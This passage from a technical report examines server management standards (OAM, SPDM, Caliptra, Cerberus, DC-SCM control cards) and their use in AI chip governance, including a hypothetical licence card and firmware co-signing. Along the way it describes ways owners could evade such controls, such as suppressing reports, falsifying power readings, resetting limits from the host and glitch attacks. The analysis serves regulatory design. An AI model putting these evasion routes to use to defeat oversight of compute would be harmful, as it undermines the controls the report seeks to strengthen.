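Blocker and colleagues want the DMTF standards to cover as much as possible, but call a separate route for vendors' own data "unavoidable". They therefore define a common header for vendor messages. The header gives the company that defined the message, the message type and the length. The vendor decides what the rest of the message means. A BMC can recognise an NVIDIA message from the header but needs NVIDIA's documentation to interpret the contents.

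BMC code from Google shows what such messages can contain. It applies the OCP's format to a numbered list of properties, apparently for NVIDIA hardware, since one property concerns NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs. The list includes maximum and minimum power limits, clock speeds, a rack identifier and a slot number. The rack and slot values could help a verifier work out which accelerators are located together, if it had reason to trust the values. The minimum power limit suggests that an operator can slow these accelerators by limiting their power but can't switch them off that way.

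None of the mandatory items counts arithmetic operations or identifies a workload. Power readings can distinguish a busy accelerator from an idle one, and the Open Compute Project recommends that they be accurate to within 2%. Traffic between modules might provide further clues, since training a large model usually involves heavy, regular communication. But serving a large model from eight accelerators could produce similar readings.

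The readings are also easier to falsify than an attestation report. An accelerator signs its SPDM measurements, but an ordinary PLDM reading has no signature, so the BMC or satellite controller could report 200 watts when the accelerator was using 900. SPDM can protect other messages with encryption, but Blocker and colleagues don't list this as a required capability. A regulator could compare the reported total with an electricity meter outside the server. If eight accelerators each under-reported by 700 watts, the gap would be 5.6 kilowatts.

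### Which accelerators use OAM

Intel's Gaudi and Gaudi2 follow the OAM specification, according to Intel's *Habana Deep Learning Solutions Support OCP OAM Specification*. AMD sells the Instinct MI300X in the same format, with eight modules on a UBB. Two AMD engineers are listed as leaders of the OCP's accelerator group.

NVIDIA uses its own SXM modules, which don't fit an OAM baseboard. But in May 2022 it contributed to the OCP a specification for the form of its HGX baseboard, which holds the SXM modules in many eight-GPU servers. Blocker and colleagues treat HGX as an example of a UBB, and Sathappan and colleagues label the GPUs on an HGX board "OAM". The OCP's management requirements therefore apply to a much wider range of hardware than OAM modules alone. A regulator's rule for "OAM accelerators" could accidentally exclude NVIDIA's SXM modules.

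Google designs its own boards for its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). According to the Open Compute Project's *Hardware Management*, Google engineers helped write the management requirements and lead the OCP's work on satellite management controllers. Their involvement makes it plausible that TPUs use similar protocols, but it doesn't establish that TPUs meet the OCP's requirements.

The OCP says cloud companies and server makers have widely adopted OAM, but its specification gives no shipment figures, so OAM's share of AI computing is unclear. Its share of new systems may well be falling. In August 2024, the accelerator group reported a noticeable drop in its own activity (Open Compute Project, *OCP-SVR-OAI-Open_Accelerator_Infrastructure*, 2024). New designs were outgrowing the OAM and UBB in power and scale, and large customers wanted whole racks built to their own needs. PCIe cards were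 also taking some of the market for accelerators below 1,000 watts.

By the OCP's October 2025 summit, NVIDIA, AMD and Meta were all presenting rack-scale systems, according to Futurum Group's *2025 OCP Summit*. One NVIDIA design, Kyber, links 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Offers a Preview of What’s Next for Gigawatt-Scale AI Factories*. In such a system, an eight-module baseboard is no longer the natural unit to inspect or license. A rule based on Redfish and SPDM could still apply to each tray and accelerator if the maker supported the same functions.

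### When management traffic stops

The OAM draft doesn't require a module to stop or slow down when it loses contact with the BMC. Blocker and colleagues treat a BMC restart as routine, with the BMC discovering the accelerators again afterward. Operators restart BMCs to install new firmware, and they wouldn't want a month-long training run to fail each time. An accelerator therefore probably keeps computing without management traffic, although its maker could program it to behave differently.

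An owner can exploit this without disrupting cooling. The BMC often needs the accelerators' temperatures to control the fans, but the owner can let it manage the fans as usual and block only the reports that leave the building. The accelerators could not detect that the reports had stopped reaching a regulator.

The OAM draft also doesn't specify whether a power limit survives a restart, and the mandatory command that restores default settings might remove it. A regulator that relied on a power limit would have to check it repeatedly, or require accelerators to slow down automatically unless they kept receiving permission to run at full speed.

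### Whether the accelerator checks who is in charge

SPDM lets the BMC authenticate an accelerator. It can also let the accelerator authenticate the BMC, but Blocker and colleagues don't require that. An accelerator could therefore meet their requirements and still accept a power limit or reset from any device that can send messages on its management bus.

In the power-limit example, the BMC checks the operator's login at the start. Someone who installs a substitute control card or reprograms the satellite controller can send commands from there without the operator's password. They may be able to disrupt jobs as well as change power limits. Blocker and colleagues define Redfish commands that cause memory and PCIe errors so operators can test how their software handles them.

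Firmware updates are better protected, because signature checks apply no matter who sends the update. The security section of the OAM draft requires secure boot and ways to block old firmware versions and revoke a compromised signing key. The section on updates, however, says only that modules "should" support secure boot. The draft only recommends attestation, so a module could comply without being able to prove what firmware it runs.

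The JTAG interface is another possible means of access. The draft requires makers to disable JTAG's more powerful debugging functions for remote users but allows these functions to be unlocked through physical access or with a cryptographic token, so an owner may be able to use them.

DMTF's authorization specification from December 2025 could give accelerators a standard way to check who is sending a command. At a workshop that October, DMTF presented it as a system of credentials and policies that control access to a device's management functions. A chipmaker could use it to make an accelerator accept a higher power limit only from the holder of a particular key. The accelerator would need a version of SPDM that supports authorization, as DMTF notes, so existing products would need at least new firmware.

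### Commands from the host

An owner may be able to control an accelerator without the BMC. The OAM draft requires the supplier to provide software that updates the module's firmware from the host, and recommends similar software for setting power limits. These "in-band" commands travel over the same connection as the accelerator's work. The draft doesn't specify which power limit applies if the BMC and the host set different ones.

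DMTF is adding more ways for the host to reach management controllers. In April 2025 it extended its standard for host-sent MCTP messages to several more types of connection. In September it published a way for host software to communicate through shared memory with a satellite controller inside a chip. These additions are useful to operators, but each adds a route that a regulator would have to check.

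This weakens any rule that depends only on the control card. If the BMC limited an accelerator to 500 watts, the owner might be able to restore the 1,000-watt limit from the host's operating system without touching the card. The chipmaker could prevent this by programming the accelerator to apply the lower of the BMC's and the host's limits. The owner could then reduce power from the host, but to raise it above 500 watts they would have to change the BMC's setting or install different accelerator firmware, which the chipmaker would have to sign.

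## Which products contain these parts and what outside reviews have found

As of late 2026, the clearest public examples of chips with Caliptra are management controllers, not AI accelerators. Control cards are easier to find in AI servers, but it is often unclear which version of the OCP standard they follow.

### Caliptra from forecast to product

In 2022, SemiAnalysis predicted that Caliptra would go into all data-center chips. After speaking to engineers, it expected Microsoft and Google to require Caliptra in every processor, network chip and storage controller they bought. Both companies were aiming to have it in their own chips in 2024, with AMD soon after. An analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE (2022) was more cautious and gave Caliptra "a good chance" of success.

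Progress since then has been slower, or at least less visible. In *Caliptra @ OCP Global Summit 2024* (2024), CHIPS Alliance congratulated partners on integrating Caliptra 1.x. A year later, Bryankel claimed "broad adoption" on Microsoft's behalf but named no products.

Before selling a chip, a chipmaker that integrates Caliptra still has to add fuses, a source of random numbers and physical protections, send the finished design to a factory (the "tape-out"), and test the chips that come back. EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust* points out that an open specification isn't enough to get a chip certified or into production. Rambus therefore sells supporting circuitry that sits beside an unmodified Caliptra core.

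PUFsecurity (2026), which also sells supporting circuitry, says its component is in Caliptra products from Aspeed, which makes the BMC on the Argus card. ServeTheHome lists Caliptra among the new features of Aspeed's AST2700, the successor to that BMC, and shows the new chip on a DC-SCM card.

A server with an AST2700 doesn't necessarily use Caliptra to start. Boot code for this chip in QEMU, a program that imitates hardware, supports booting with or without Caliptra. A buyer would need to ask the server's maker which option the server uses.

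Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its control chip and has demonstrated it with servers that use AMD's Genoa and Turin processors. Version 1.0 works only in passive mode, so it can report unapproved firmware but can't block it. The demonstration doesn't show that the AMD processors themselves contain Caliptra.

In both the Aspeed and Axiado chips, Caliptra answers only for the management controller, not for the accelerators.

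### The founders and their suppliers

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded Caliptra, but their membership doesn't show which of their products contain it.

Microsoft has said the most about its own servers. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) lists Caliptra and DC-SCM as parts of Azure's design. It describes only one Microsoft security chip, the Integrated HSM, as deployed in all new Azure servers in 2025. The Integrated HSM's firmware derives from Cerberus.

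Google backs both Caliptra and OpenTitan, so its use of OpenTitan can be mistaken for use of Caliptra. Caliptra reuses some of OpenTitan's circuitry, but the chips are different. According to TechRadar's *Chromebooks and data centers today, Pixel and more tomorrow*, OpenTitan chips are on sale in a few Chromebooks, and Google planned to use them in its data centers in 2026.

NVIDIA's BlueField-4, a network card with its own processor, has a hardware root of trust and supports attestation over SPDM 1.1, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Launches BlueField-4 DPU*. A verifier could use the card's attestation reports whether or not its root of trust is Caliptra. It is unclear which NVIDIA or AMD accelerators on sale contain Caliptra, and in which mode.

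Other companies have taken part without clearly announcing a product:

- Marvell is helping to write a method for Caliptra to distribute encryption keys within a chip. The programme in CHIPS Alliance (2026) included a talk on it at the OCP's October summit.
- Engineers from Samsung, one of the three drive makers behind L.O.C.K., were due to speak at the same summit about getting it through US government certification, which suggests that the company is preparing a product.
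- Nuvoton, which makes BMCs, and ScaleFlux, which makes storage devices, are members of the community listed on the Caliptra project's website.

PUFsecurity also says several large memory makers and some networking chips use its component. It doesn't name them or make clear whether the memory products or chips contain Caliptra.

### Intel's position

Intel was not one of Caliptra's four founders, but it has joined some of the related work. ABI Research lists it as a core member of a group that also includes those founders. CHIPS Alliance lists Intel as a Silver member, and an Intel engineer was due to join an October 2026 panel covering Caliptra's role in attesting AI workloads.

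None of this commits Intel to putting Caliptra in its Xeon processors. Intel already has Boot Guard, its own check on early firmware, and is writing its own profile for attestation reports. NVIDIA's DGX B300 uses two Xeons as host processors, so a rule requiring Caliptra in every major chip could exclude that server even if NVIDIA put Caliptra in all its GPUs. A rule requiring a signed report in a standard format would be easier for both companies to meet.

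### Control cards in AI servers

NVIDIA's firmware list for the DGX B300 includes a logic chip on a control card, so at least one current eight-GPU server has such a card. The list doesn't establish that the card follows the OCP's pin layout or would work in another company's server.

HPE and Lenovo both sell servers with a card they call a DC-SCM, but it is less clear which of their eight-GPU models use one, or which version of the specification each card follows. The firmest claims of compliance come from companies that make or design the cards, such as Flex and Antmicro.

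| Product | Part | Date of evidence | Evidence | Is the feature enabled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspeed AST2700 | Caliptra, version unclear | October 2026 | PUFsecurity and ServeTheHome | Depends on the server |
| Axiado control chip | Caliptra 1.0, passive mode | Undated | Axiado | Optional |
| New Azure servers | Integrated HSM, with firmware based on Cerberus | 2025 | Kelly | In use, according to Microsoft |
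| Azure servers | DC-SCM | 2025 | Kelly | Part of the design, share of servers unclear |
| NVIDIA DGX B300 | Control card, OCP version unclear | 2026 | NVIDIA's firmware guide | Card in use, its security functions unclear |
| HPE servers with iLO on a card | DC-SCM with HPE's pairing | 2025 | HPE's guide and service notice | Yes, once an administrator pairs the parts |
| Cloudflare's Argus servers | DC-SCM 2.0 | 2023 | Nguyen and colleagues | Root of trust checks BMC and boot firmware |

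### How S.A.F.E. reviews work

The OCP's main programme for outside reviews of firmware is the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.). Cloud companies had been commissioning their own audits of suppliers' firmware, so a supplier might go through a similar review for each customer. Under S.A.F.E., a supplier can use one review for all of them (Open Compute Project, *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement*, 2023).

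A device's maker chooses a reviewer from a list that an OCP committee approves. MCADCafe's *Open Compute Project Tackles Data Center Hardware and Firmware Security* names Atredis Partners, IOActive and NCC Group as the first reviewers, with AMD, SK hynix and Intel also taking part. Keysight's *OCP SAFE Security Evaluation* advertises the same service. New reviewers serve a one-year probation. A reviewer can't be controlled by a company it audits or have ties to a firm that sells exploits. The OCP can withdraw a reviewer's approval.

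There are three scopes, and each builds on the previous one:

- Scope 1 covers the source code and architecture. Reviewers look for ways around secure boot, passwords left in the code and similar mistakes.
- Scope 2 covers the boundaries between parts of a device, such as a protected processor and the main one.
- Scope 3 covers physical attacks, such as glitches and measurements of power use. IOActive (2026) recommends reviewing the circuit design as well, if possible.

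*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes a recent physical test in which NCC Group tried to bypass a chip's secure boot by disturbing the chip's operation. NCC Group quickly showed that such attacks were plausible.

The maker receives a detailed report, usually under a confidentiality agreement. The public gets a description of the scope and a short signed report that identifies the firmware by its hash and lists a summary and severity score for each vulnerability. A verifier could compare that hash with the one in an attestation report to confirm that the device is running reviewed firmware.

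A S.A.F.E. review establishes that a reviewer examined the firmware using a common method, but it has no pass mark, according to Kondziela and colleagues. The short report can list flaws that are still unresolved. The Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* nevertheless describes a device as an "approved product" once the reviewer submits the report.

PUFsecurity announced its "Scope 3 approval" in October 2026. The review covered how well the company's component resists physical attack. Aspeed's finished chip could still have weaknesses that a review of one component would not find.

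The maker also decides whether to publish the review. It can keep a bad one private, but then it can't claim the endorsement. It can also withhold individual findings while it fixes them, typically for up to 90 days. A regulator that relied only on the public reports would see a favourable selection of products, and might want the confidential reports too.

Every production firmware version is supposed to be reviewed, with later reviews focusing on what changed. This is difficult for a BMC because its maker normally signs all its software as one image, so any update changes the image's hash. At the 2026 summit, engineers from Microsoft and KonaSense were due to propose separate measurements and public records for each software package.

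The most relevant early example for AI chips is AMD's Instinct MI300X. Microsoft reported in 2023 that AMD was among the first companies to prototype a published short report, which it did for that product line.

### The 2023 review of Caliptra

Microsoft commissioned NCC Group to review Caliptra's firmware in August and September 2023, before version 1.0. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the review. They examined the read-only start-up code, the first-stage firmware and the runtime firmware, but looked at the circuit design only when they needed to.

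NCC Group's *Public Report Caliptra Security Assessment* lists 26 vulnerabilities in Caliptra. Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *Caliptra Security Assessment*, rated one in the start-up code as high risk. It could have let a malicious host chip get Caliptra to approve a clean firmware image and then run a different one. Other flaws could have corrupted the records of the service that derives keys from measurements. By 13 October, NCC had retested the code and confirmed that the developers had correctly fixed every reported flaw.

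Kisliakov and colleagues praised the choice of Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. However, the firmware contained hundreds of sections marked "unsafe", which turn off some of those protections. The reviewers didn't have time to check them all, so they focused on the ones an attacker could reach from outside.

Kisliakov and colleagues were less satisfied with Caliptra's defences against glitch attacks. The defences protected only some functions in the start-up code. Software defences of this kind make a glitch less likely to work but don't rule it out, and an attacker who has the chip can keep trying. The reviewers recommended sensors in the silicon, which Caliptra leaves to each chipmaker.

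The review was independent of the chipmakers' engineering teams, but it came from a small community. Eric Eilertson of Microsoft, one of the two people for whom NCC prepared the report, and Jeremy Boone, one of the report's authors, both helped write the S.A.F.E. framework. Such overlap is common in a specialised field and isn't evidence of a biased result, but a regulator might reasonably want to choose its own reviewer.

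### Flaws disclosed in 2026

The Caliptra project now issues its own entries in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. Each entry in the table has a severity score out of 10.

| Entry | Affected versions | Severity | Possible effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5818 | Runtime firmware 2.0.0–2.0.1 and 2.1.0 | 7.2, high | Unapproved MCU firmware gets past a check during an update | 2.0.2 and 2.1.1 unaffected |
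| CVE-2026-7328 | Runtime firmware 2.1.0 | 6.8, medium | Caliptra stops responding | Only 2.1.0 listed as affected |
| CVE-2026-11835 | Read-only code 2.1.0–2.1.1 | 5.6, medium | Attestation reports the approved firmware after a change | 2.1.2 unaffected |
| CVE-2026-6458 | Runtime firmware 2.0.0–2.0.1 and 2.1.0 | 5.1, medium | Some changes to encrypted data go unnoticed | Later versions not listed as affected |
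| CVE-2026-11836 | Read-only code 2.0.0–2.0.2 and 2.1.0–2.1.1, and some firmware | 1.8, low | Permission to debug one device works on another with the same authority | No fix listed |

The most serious flaw affects the MCU, the second processor that Caliptra is supposed to control in subsystem mode. NVIDIA's security researchers found it, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026). The description in OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) lists version 2.0.1 as affected, but the entry's automatically extracted data lists it as the fix. A verifier that used only the extracted data could accept a vulnerable version.

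The scores may also understate the risk to a regulator. The scoring method lowers a flaw's score if the attacker needs high privileges, as with both the MCU flaw and the attestation flaw, but a server's owner may already have some of those privileges. NCC's reviewers warned in 2023 that an attacker can combine low-risk flaws into a more serious attack.

A chip made with version 2.1.0 or 2.1.1 of the read-only code will keep the attestation flaw, because that code can't be updated. According to the US National Vulnerability Database, an attacker can exploit the flaw only after taking over the MCU's firmware, and also needs access to certain unprotected memory. A chipmaker could therefore reduce the risk by restricting that access. Few chips on sale are likely to contain this code, because the 2.1 design came out only in October 2025.

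Caspia Technologies (2026) claims that an automated tool it sells found ten critical and more than 50 high-priority items in Caliptra's circuit design. The company disclosed details of only one type of problem, which concerned glitches, and said it was sharing the results with people in the industry. Automated tools often raise false alarms, so these findings are better treated as leads until engineers confirm them.

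Caliptra's flaws are better documented in public than those of many security chips, partly because outsiders can read the design, so the number of entries in the table shouldn't count heavily against it. But version 2 added blocking, recovery and control over a second processor, so a regulator that relies on Caliptra to block firmware would depend on its newest code. Three of the flaws in the table concern these newer functions or the debugging controls.

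### The record of BMC firmware

The most important recent BMC flaw, CVE-2024-54085, was in MegaRAC, firmware from AMI that many server makers use. It let a remote attacker bypass the login and take control of the BMC, and it received the maximum severity score of 10. The security company Eclypsium disclosed it in March 2025. Affected products included HPE's Cray XD670, a server for eight NVIDIA GPUs.

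In June 2025, the flaw became the first BMC flaw that CISA added to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The listing is good evidence of real attacks, but it doesn't show how many AI servers were attacked.

AMI released a fix, which server makers had to adapt before operators could install it. Until it was installed, the vulnerable firmware would still have passed a signature check.

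A separate root of trust, such as the AST1060 on a control card, could stop an intruder from installing unsigned BMC firmware. It wouldn't necessarily stop them from using the BMC's ordinary functions, such as switching the server off. For a rule on AI hardware, this means an outsider might be able to suppress or falsify the BMC's reports without the owner's knowledge.

### How much installed AI hardware could use each part

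Caliptra's share of installed accelerators is unknown but probably small, because its 1.0 specification dates from March 2024 and a large chip takes years to design. Its founding companies had early access, so some of their recent chips may contain it. A specification dated July 2025 introduced subsystem mode, which can block unapproved firmware, and probably almost no accelerators in use today have it.

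Cerberus is mainly relevant to Azure, and it is unclear how many Azure servers contain the original chip.

Control cards are probably in more AI servers than Caliptra is. An owner can install new firmware on an existing card if the necessary parties have signed the firmware, but can't add a card to a server built without a slot for one.

Signed reports from the chipmakers' own roots of trust may be the most widely available starting point, since NVIDIA already supports SPDM in products such as BlueField. A verifier would have to handle each maker's certificates and measurements.

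Better estimates would require a list of AI chips with the version and mode of any Caliptra inside, shipment figures for servers with control cards, and a record of which security features operators have switched on. Chipmakers and server makers have most of the chip and shipment data. The large cloud companies probably have the security-feature records for their own fleets, because they need them to run their verifiers.

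## Building a governance retrofit from these standards

A regulator can use signed reports to identify a device and the firmware it loaded. Most proposals for governing AI hardware would also require a chip to report its work or location, and some would require it to stop working unless it has permission.

### What the proposals ask of a machine

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe four mechanisms:

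- Verifiable training and inference: the chip signs measurements of its work, such as the number of operations.
- Verifiable cluster configuration: the chip proves which other chips it is connected to, and may refuse to connect to more.
- Location verification: the chip signs replies to servers in known places, which estimate its distance from the delay.
- Offline licensing: each licence lets the chip do a certain amount of work. The chip then slows down or stops until its operator supplies another licence.

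O'Gara and colleagues consider retrofits especially valuable because factories keep producing chips without these mechanisms, and a redesign could take years.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal for a more ambitious approach, which would seal each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a secure processor that could inspect and block everything going in or out. None of the OCP designs has that much access to an accelerator's data. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends pursuing offline licensing in parallel with work on such enclosures.

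*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, five include reports of computing use, four include kill switches, and three include licensing through firmware. The OCP designs can already supply the device identities that a registry needs, but licensing and kill switches are further from ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for feasibility and lists hardware off-switches and on-chip metering among those that still need research and development.

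### Matching functions to parts

The table assumes that the part is already in the server.

| Function | Cerberus | Caliptra | Control card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify itself | Available | Available | Available, if the card has a root of trust |
| Report firmware | Available, for firmware it guards | Available, for its own chip | Available, for BMC and boot firmware |
| Report power use | Unsupported | Needs new firmware | Needs new firmware to sign the readings |
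| Count computations | Unsupported | Needs new firmware, or new hardware for a secure count | Needs new hardware |
| Report location | Needs new firmware | Needs new firmware | Needs new firmware |
| Require a licence | Needs new firmware | Needs new firmware in subsystem mode, unsupported in passive mode | Needs new firmware, and new hardware if only the BMC controls power |
| Refuse to run | Available, for unapproved firmware | Available in subsystem mode, unsupported in passive mode | Available, by withholding host power |

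Where the table lists new firmware for Caliptra, the accelerator's main firmware would usually have to change too. For example, the accelerator would have to count its own computations and pass the total to Caliptra for signing. According to Ansari, NVIDIA's H100 GPUs already have counters for arithmetic operations, data transfers and power. But they are meant for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against an adversary.

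Location reports need little new hardware because all three parts can sign a reply to a challenge. Ansari cites an estimate that a software-based scheme with several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The difficulty is timing, because each millisecond of round-trip delay corresponds to about 100 kilometres of optical fibre. If a control card's signing time varied by 5 milliseconds, the distance estimate would be uncertain by about 500 kilometres. An owner can also make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a prohibited location whenever they can't rule that out.

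### Accelerators without Caliptra

Caliptra is circuitry, so no update can add it to a finished chip. Replacing existing chips would be slow. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that accelerators with built-in governance hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) accepts that much of the world's computing capacity would stay outside such a scheme during the transition. It argues that rules covering new chips can still be effective because the share of uncovered capacity then falls.

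An accelerator without Caliptra may still have its maker's own root of trust. Petrie and Aarne suggest that new firmware could make existing accelerators require occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. Secure boot accepts only signed firmware, so the chipmaker would have to help install it. The requirement wouldn't stop an owner who could use a glitch attack to get other firmware past the signature check.

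If the chipmaker won't help, a regulator has to rely on evidence from outside the chip, such as power and network measurements. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether such methods can cover every chip that lacks built-in security. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether the timing and memory behaviour of test computations can reveal how busy a GPU is, because current GPUs provide few readings that an outsider can trust.

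### Accelerators with Caliptra

A chipmaker could sign new accelerator firmware that logs use or checks licences. Caliptra could report whether the chip had loaded this firmware and, in subsystem mode, block versions without these features.

New Caliptra firmware could also withhold the "go" signal until it had checked a licence. By itself, this would control only whether the accelerator starts. Stopping a running accelerator when its licence expired would be possible only if the accelerator's main firmware supported it or the chipmaker had wired the signal to the accelerator's main processors.

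The owner would also have to install the update. An owner willing to go without later security fixes could keep the old firmware, though attestation would reveal this.

### Servers with a replaceable control card

Petrie and Aarne list the DC-SCM control card as a possible place for governance logic. The card matters less to an accelerator's performance than most other parts do, operators can replace it fairly easily, and it already has access to power readings. They report that NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, uses a slightly smaller card with the same electrical interfaces as the standard one.

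They also suggest that a card might read an accelerator's memory over PCIe. But in 2025, NVIDIA's confidential computing mode blocked other companies' devices from doing this, and a skilled owner might falsify the data as it passed through other parts of the server. O'Gara and colleagues say that a component outside the AI chip has the advantage of not slowing the chip down, but that it is unclear how much of the chip's state the component would need to read to classify workloads.

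A replacement card is therefore better suited to controlling power than to describing what an accelerator computes.

### A hypothetical licence card

A hypothetical design starts from Cloudflare's Argus card and adds a regulator's public key to the root-of-trust chip. The host gets power only while this chip holds an unexpired licence. On Argus, the BMC and the programmable logic chip control host power, so the designer would have to route the power signal through the root of trust. Otherwise the owner could install BMC firmware that ignored the licence.

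Take server 17 from the attestation example, with card C17 and host board H17. The first licence works like this:

1. The card receives standby power. Its root of trust finds no licence and keeps the host off, but the BMC starts so that administrators can reach it.
2. The root of trust generates a nonce and signs a request that contains the nonce and the identities of the card and board. The BMC sends the request to the regulator.
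3. The regulator checks the request against its registry and returns a licence for one day. (The accelerators may have no power yet, so they can't send reports until the server has started.)
4. The root of trust checks the licence, deletes the nonce, starts a timer and lets the host start.
5. The accelerators send their attestation reports. If the regulator accepts them, it issues a 30-day licence in answer to a new nonce.

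The regulator's signature on each licence is

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(k_R,\; C \,\|\, B \,\|\, n \,\|\, d)$$

where $k_R$ is the regulator's private key, $C$ and $B$ are the identities of the card and board, $n$ is the nonce and $d$ is the duration. Including $C$ prevents the owner from using the licence on another card, and $n$ prevents them from using it twice. O'Gara and colleagues propose a device number and a rising licence number for the same purposes. The board needs its own signing key, because an owner could copy a plain identity record to another board.

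The timer counts only while the card has power, so the card doesn't need a trustworthy source of the date and time. The root of trust must keep the remaining time in its own protected storage. If it used ordinary flash, the owner could restore an old copy and regain time already used.

After 20 days the card requests another licence, and accepting it resets the timer to 30 days. The card allows only one outstanding request, so the owner can't stockpile licences. The owner could still hold a new licence until the old one ran out, and the server could then run for up to 40 days after the regulator's last signature, which makes refusing to renew a slow way to stop it.

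With shorter licences, a refusal to renew would take effect sooner, but an outage of the regulator's licensing service would do more harm. If every server in a large fleet renews on time, the time left on their licences is spread fairly evenly between 10 and 30 days. If the licensing service then failed, no server would stop for 10 days, after which about 5% of the fleet would stop each day. With 24-hour licences renewed after 16 hours, the first servers would stop after 8 hours and the whole fleet within a day.

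**Network loss.** If server 17 loses its outside connection on day 18, its first renewal attempt fails on day 20 and its licence expires on day 30. An administrator could carry the request out on a storage device and bring back the licence. A request with an ML-DSA signature would be about 5 kilobytes. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of licence-checking circuits across each AI chip, a design that would require about 10 kilobytes of output. The paper warns that even this amount could raise concerns about data theft at sites with no outside connection. The owner could inspect the card's request more easily if most of it were in a readable, published format.

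Cutting power as soon as the licence expires could destroy unsaved work. The card could instead warn the operator and refuse to start the server again once it shuts down, but an owner might then keep it running for months. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects to complete shutdowns because they also disrupt other workloads on the same system. Ansari describes a scheme in which an unlicensed GPU drops to 1% of its performance. A control card couldn't reliably impose that limit by itself, because the host may be able to change an accelerator's power settings.

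**Card replacement.** If C17 fails, the owner installs a spare, C58, and reports the repair. The regulator retires C17 and issues a licence that names C58 and H17. Each spare could come with a single three-day emergency licence so that the owner doesn't have to wait for the new one. In the earlier hypothetical fleet of 100,000 servers with 2,000 card failures a year, servers would run without approval for at most 6,000 server-days a year, or 0.016% of the fleet's time.

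An owner could also install an ordinary card that doesn't check licences, so the design needs a main board or accelerators that reject unapproved cards. Even if the main board rejects them, the owner might connect the accelerator tray to a different host.

### Who holds the licence key

The licence card would give the regulator, or anyone who controlled its key, power over every server in the scheme. A government could refuse renewals to put pressure on a company or another country. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states would reject a single point of control.

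Requiring several parties to sign would reduce this risk. If $k$ of $n$ parties have to sign, any $n-k+1$ of them can block a licence by refusing. With three of five, blocking a licence takes three parties. With four of five, approval is harder to abuse, but two parties can shut down the fleet. The 2024 proposal from Petrie and colleagues uses this kind of group approval for firmware updates. Under it, owners could also always return to a permanently approved basic set of rules, so the authorities couldn't keep adding restrictions. The licence card would need a similar fallback, perhaps a permanent licence for small numbers of accelerators.

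Privacy is a concern even if nobody abuses the key. Renewal requests would reveal how many servers a company has, when it expands and how often its hardware fails. O'Gara and colleagues warn that regulators with too much information and control could restrict legitimate activity. In the design from Petrie and colleagues, the device sends nothing until the owner has reviewed and approved it. The same rule could apply here, and the only consequence of refusing would be that the licence eventually runs out.

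The licence card also gives attackers new ways to cause an outage. Someone who compromised the BMC could block renewals, though the owner would have at least 10 days to notice. A flaw in the code that reads licences could be worse, because the regulator's messages come from outside the company. Adding licence commands to Caliptra would create a similar risk. *Mjolnir* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities in root-of-trust code, explains that Caliptra's hardware controls access to the mailbox that receives commands, but its firmware must check whether the sender may issue each one.

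### The published lock for Cerberus

*The PIT-Cerberus Framework* (2024), by Podder, Sovereign and colleagues, describes a prototype that tests a small part of this idea. The prototype adds a lock to the Cerberus code so that a computer won't boot if someone intercepts it during shipping. PIT stands for "protection in transit".

Before shipment, the company's server gives the Cerberus chip a registration number, and the two agree on a secret key. The buyer then unlocks the computer as follows:

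1. The buyer logs in to the company's server and asks to unlock the computer.
2. The server sends the encrypted registration number to the chip, which decrypts and checks it.
3. The chip generates a one-time password, encrypts it with the secret key and sends it to the server.
4. The server forwards the encrypted password to the buyer, for example by email.
5. The buyer enters it into the computer. The chip decrypts it, compares it with the original and allows the computer to boot.

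The chip doesn't store the buyer's identity, so a later owner can use the same process. That would also suit a regulator, which could track authorised owners on its server without changing the chips.

Podder and colleagues tested the protocol as software on two virtual Linux servers, one standing in for the Cerberus chip. The lock and unlock sequence worked, and they report that the code was compatible with three common encryption libraries. The computer stayed locked in all four failures they tested: a lost server connection, a wrong registration number, a wrong password and an undelivered email.

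They published no timing measurements and didn't test the lock on a Cerberus chip connected to a real server's flash. The results support the protocol's logic but don't show how long it would delay startup or how it would behave after a power failure. AMI, the BMC firmware company, was beta-testing the framework in 2024 and planned to use it in production, but it is unclear whether it has done so.

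The prototype would also need changes before it could serve as a licence. An unlock does not expire, so the server can keep running until someone locks or restarts it. The chip needs its own way to communicate while the host is off. Most importantly, Podder and colleagues assume that the authorised user is honest and leave replacement of the root-of-trust chip out of scope. A regulator would have to plan for an authorised user who wants to bypass the lock.

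### A regulator as an additional firmware signer

A regulator could instead approve firmware before a chip runs it. CHIPS Alliance's 2.1 specification provides for signatures from the vendor and owner only. A compulsory third signature would require at least these changes:

- The firmware image would need space for the regulator's public keys and signatures. With both of Caliptra's current signature methods, the signatures alone would add about 4.7 kilobytes.
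- The fuses would need a hash of the regulator's keys and a way to revoke a stolen key.
- The read-only start-up code would have to check the new signature, as would the code that handles updates without a restart.
- The first-stage certificate would have to cover the regulator's key, so that a verifier could tell whether the chip enforced the requirement.

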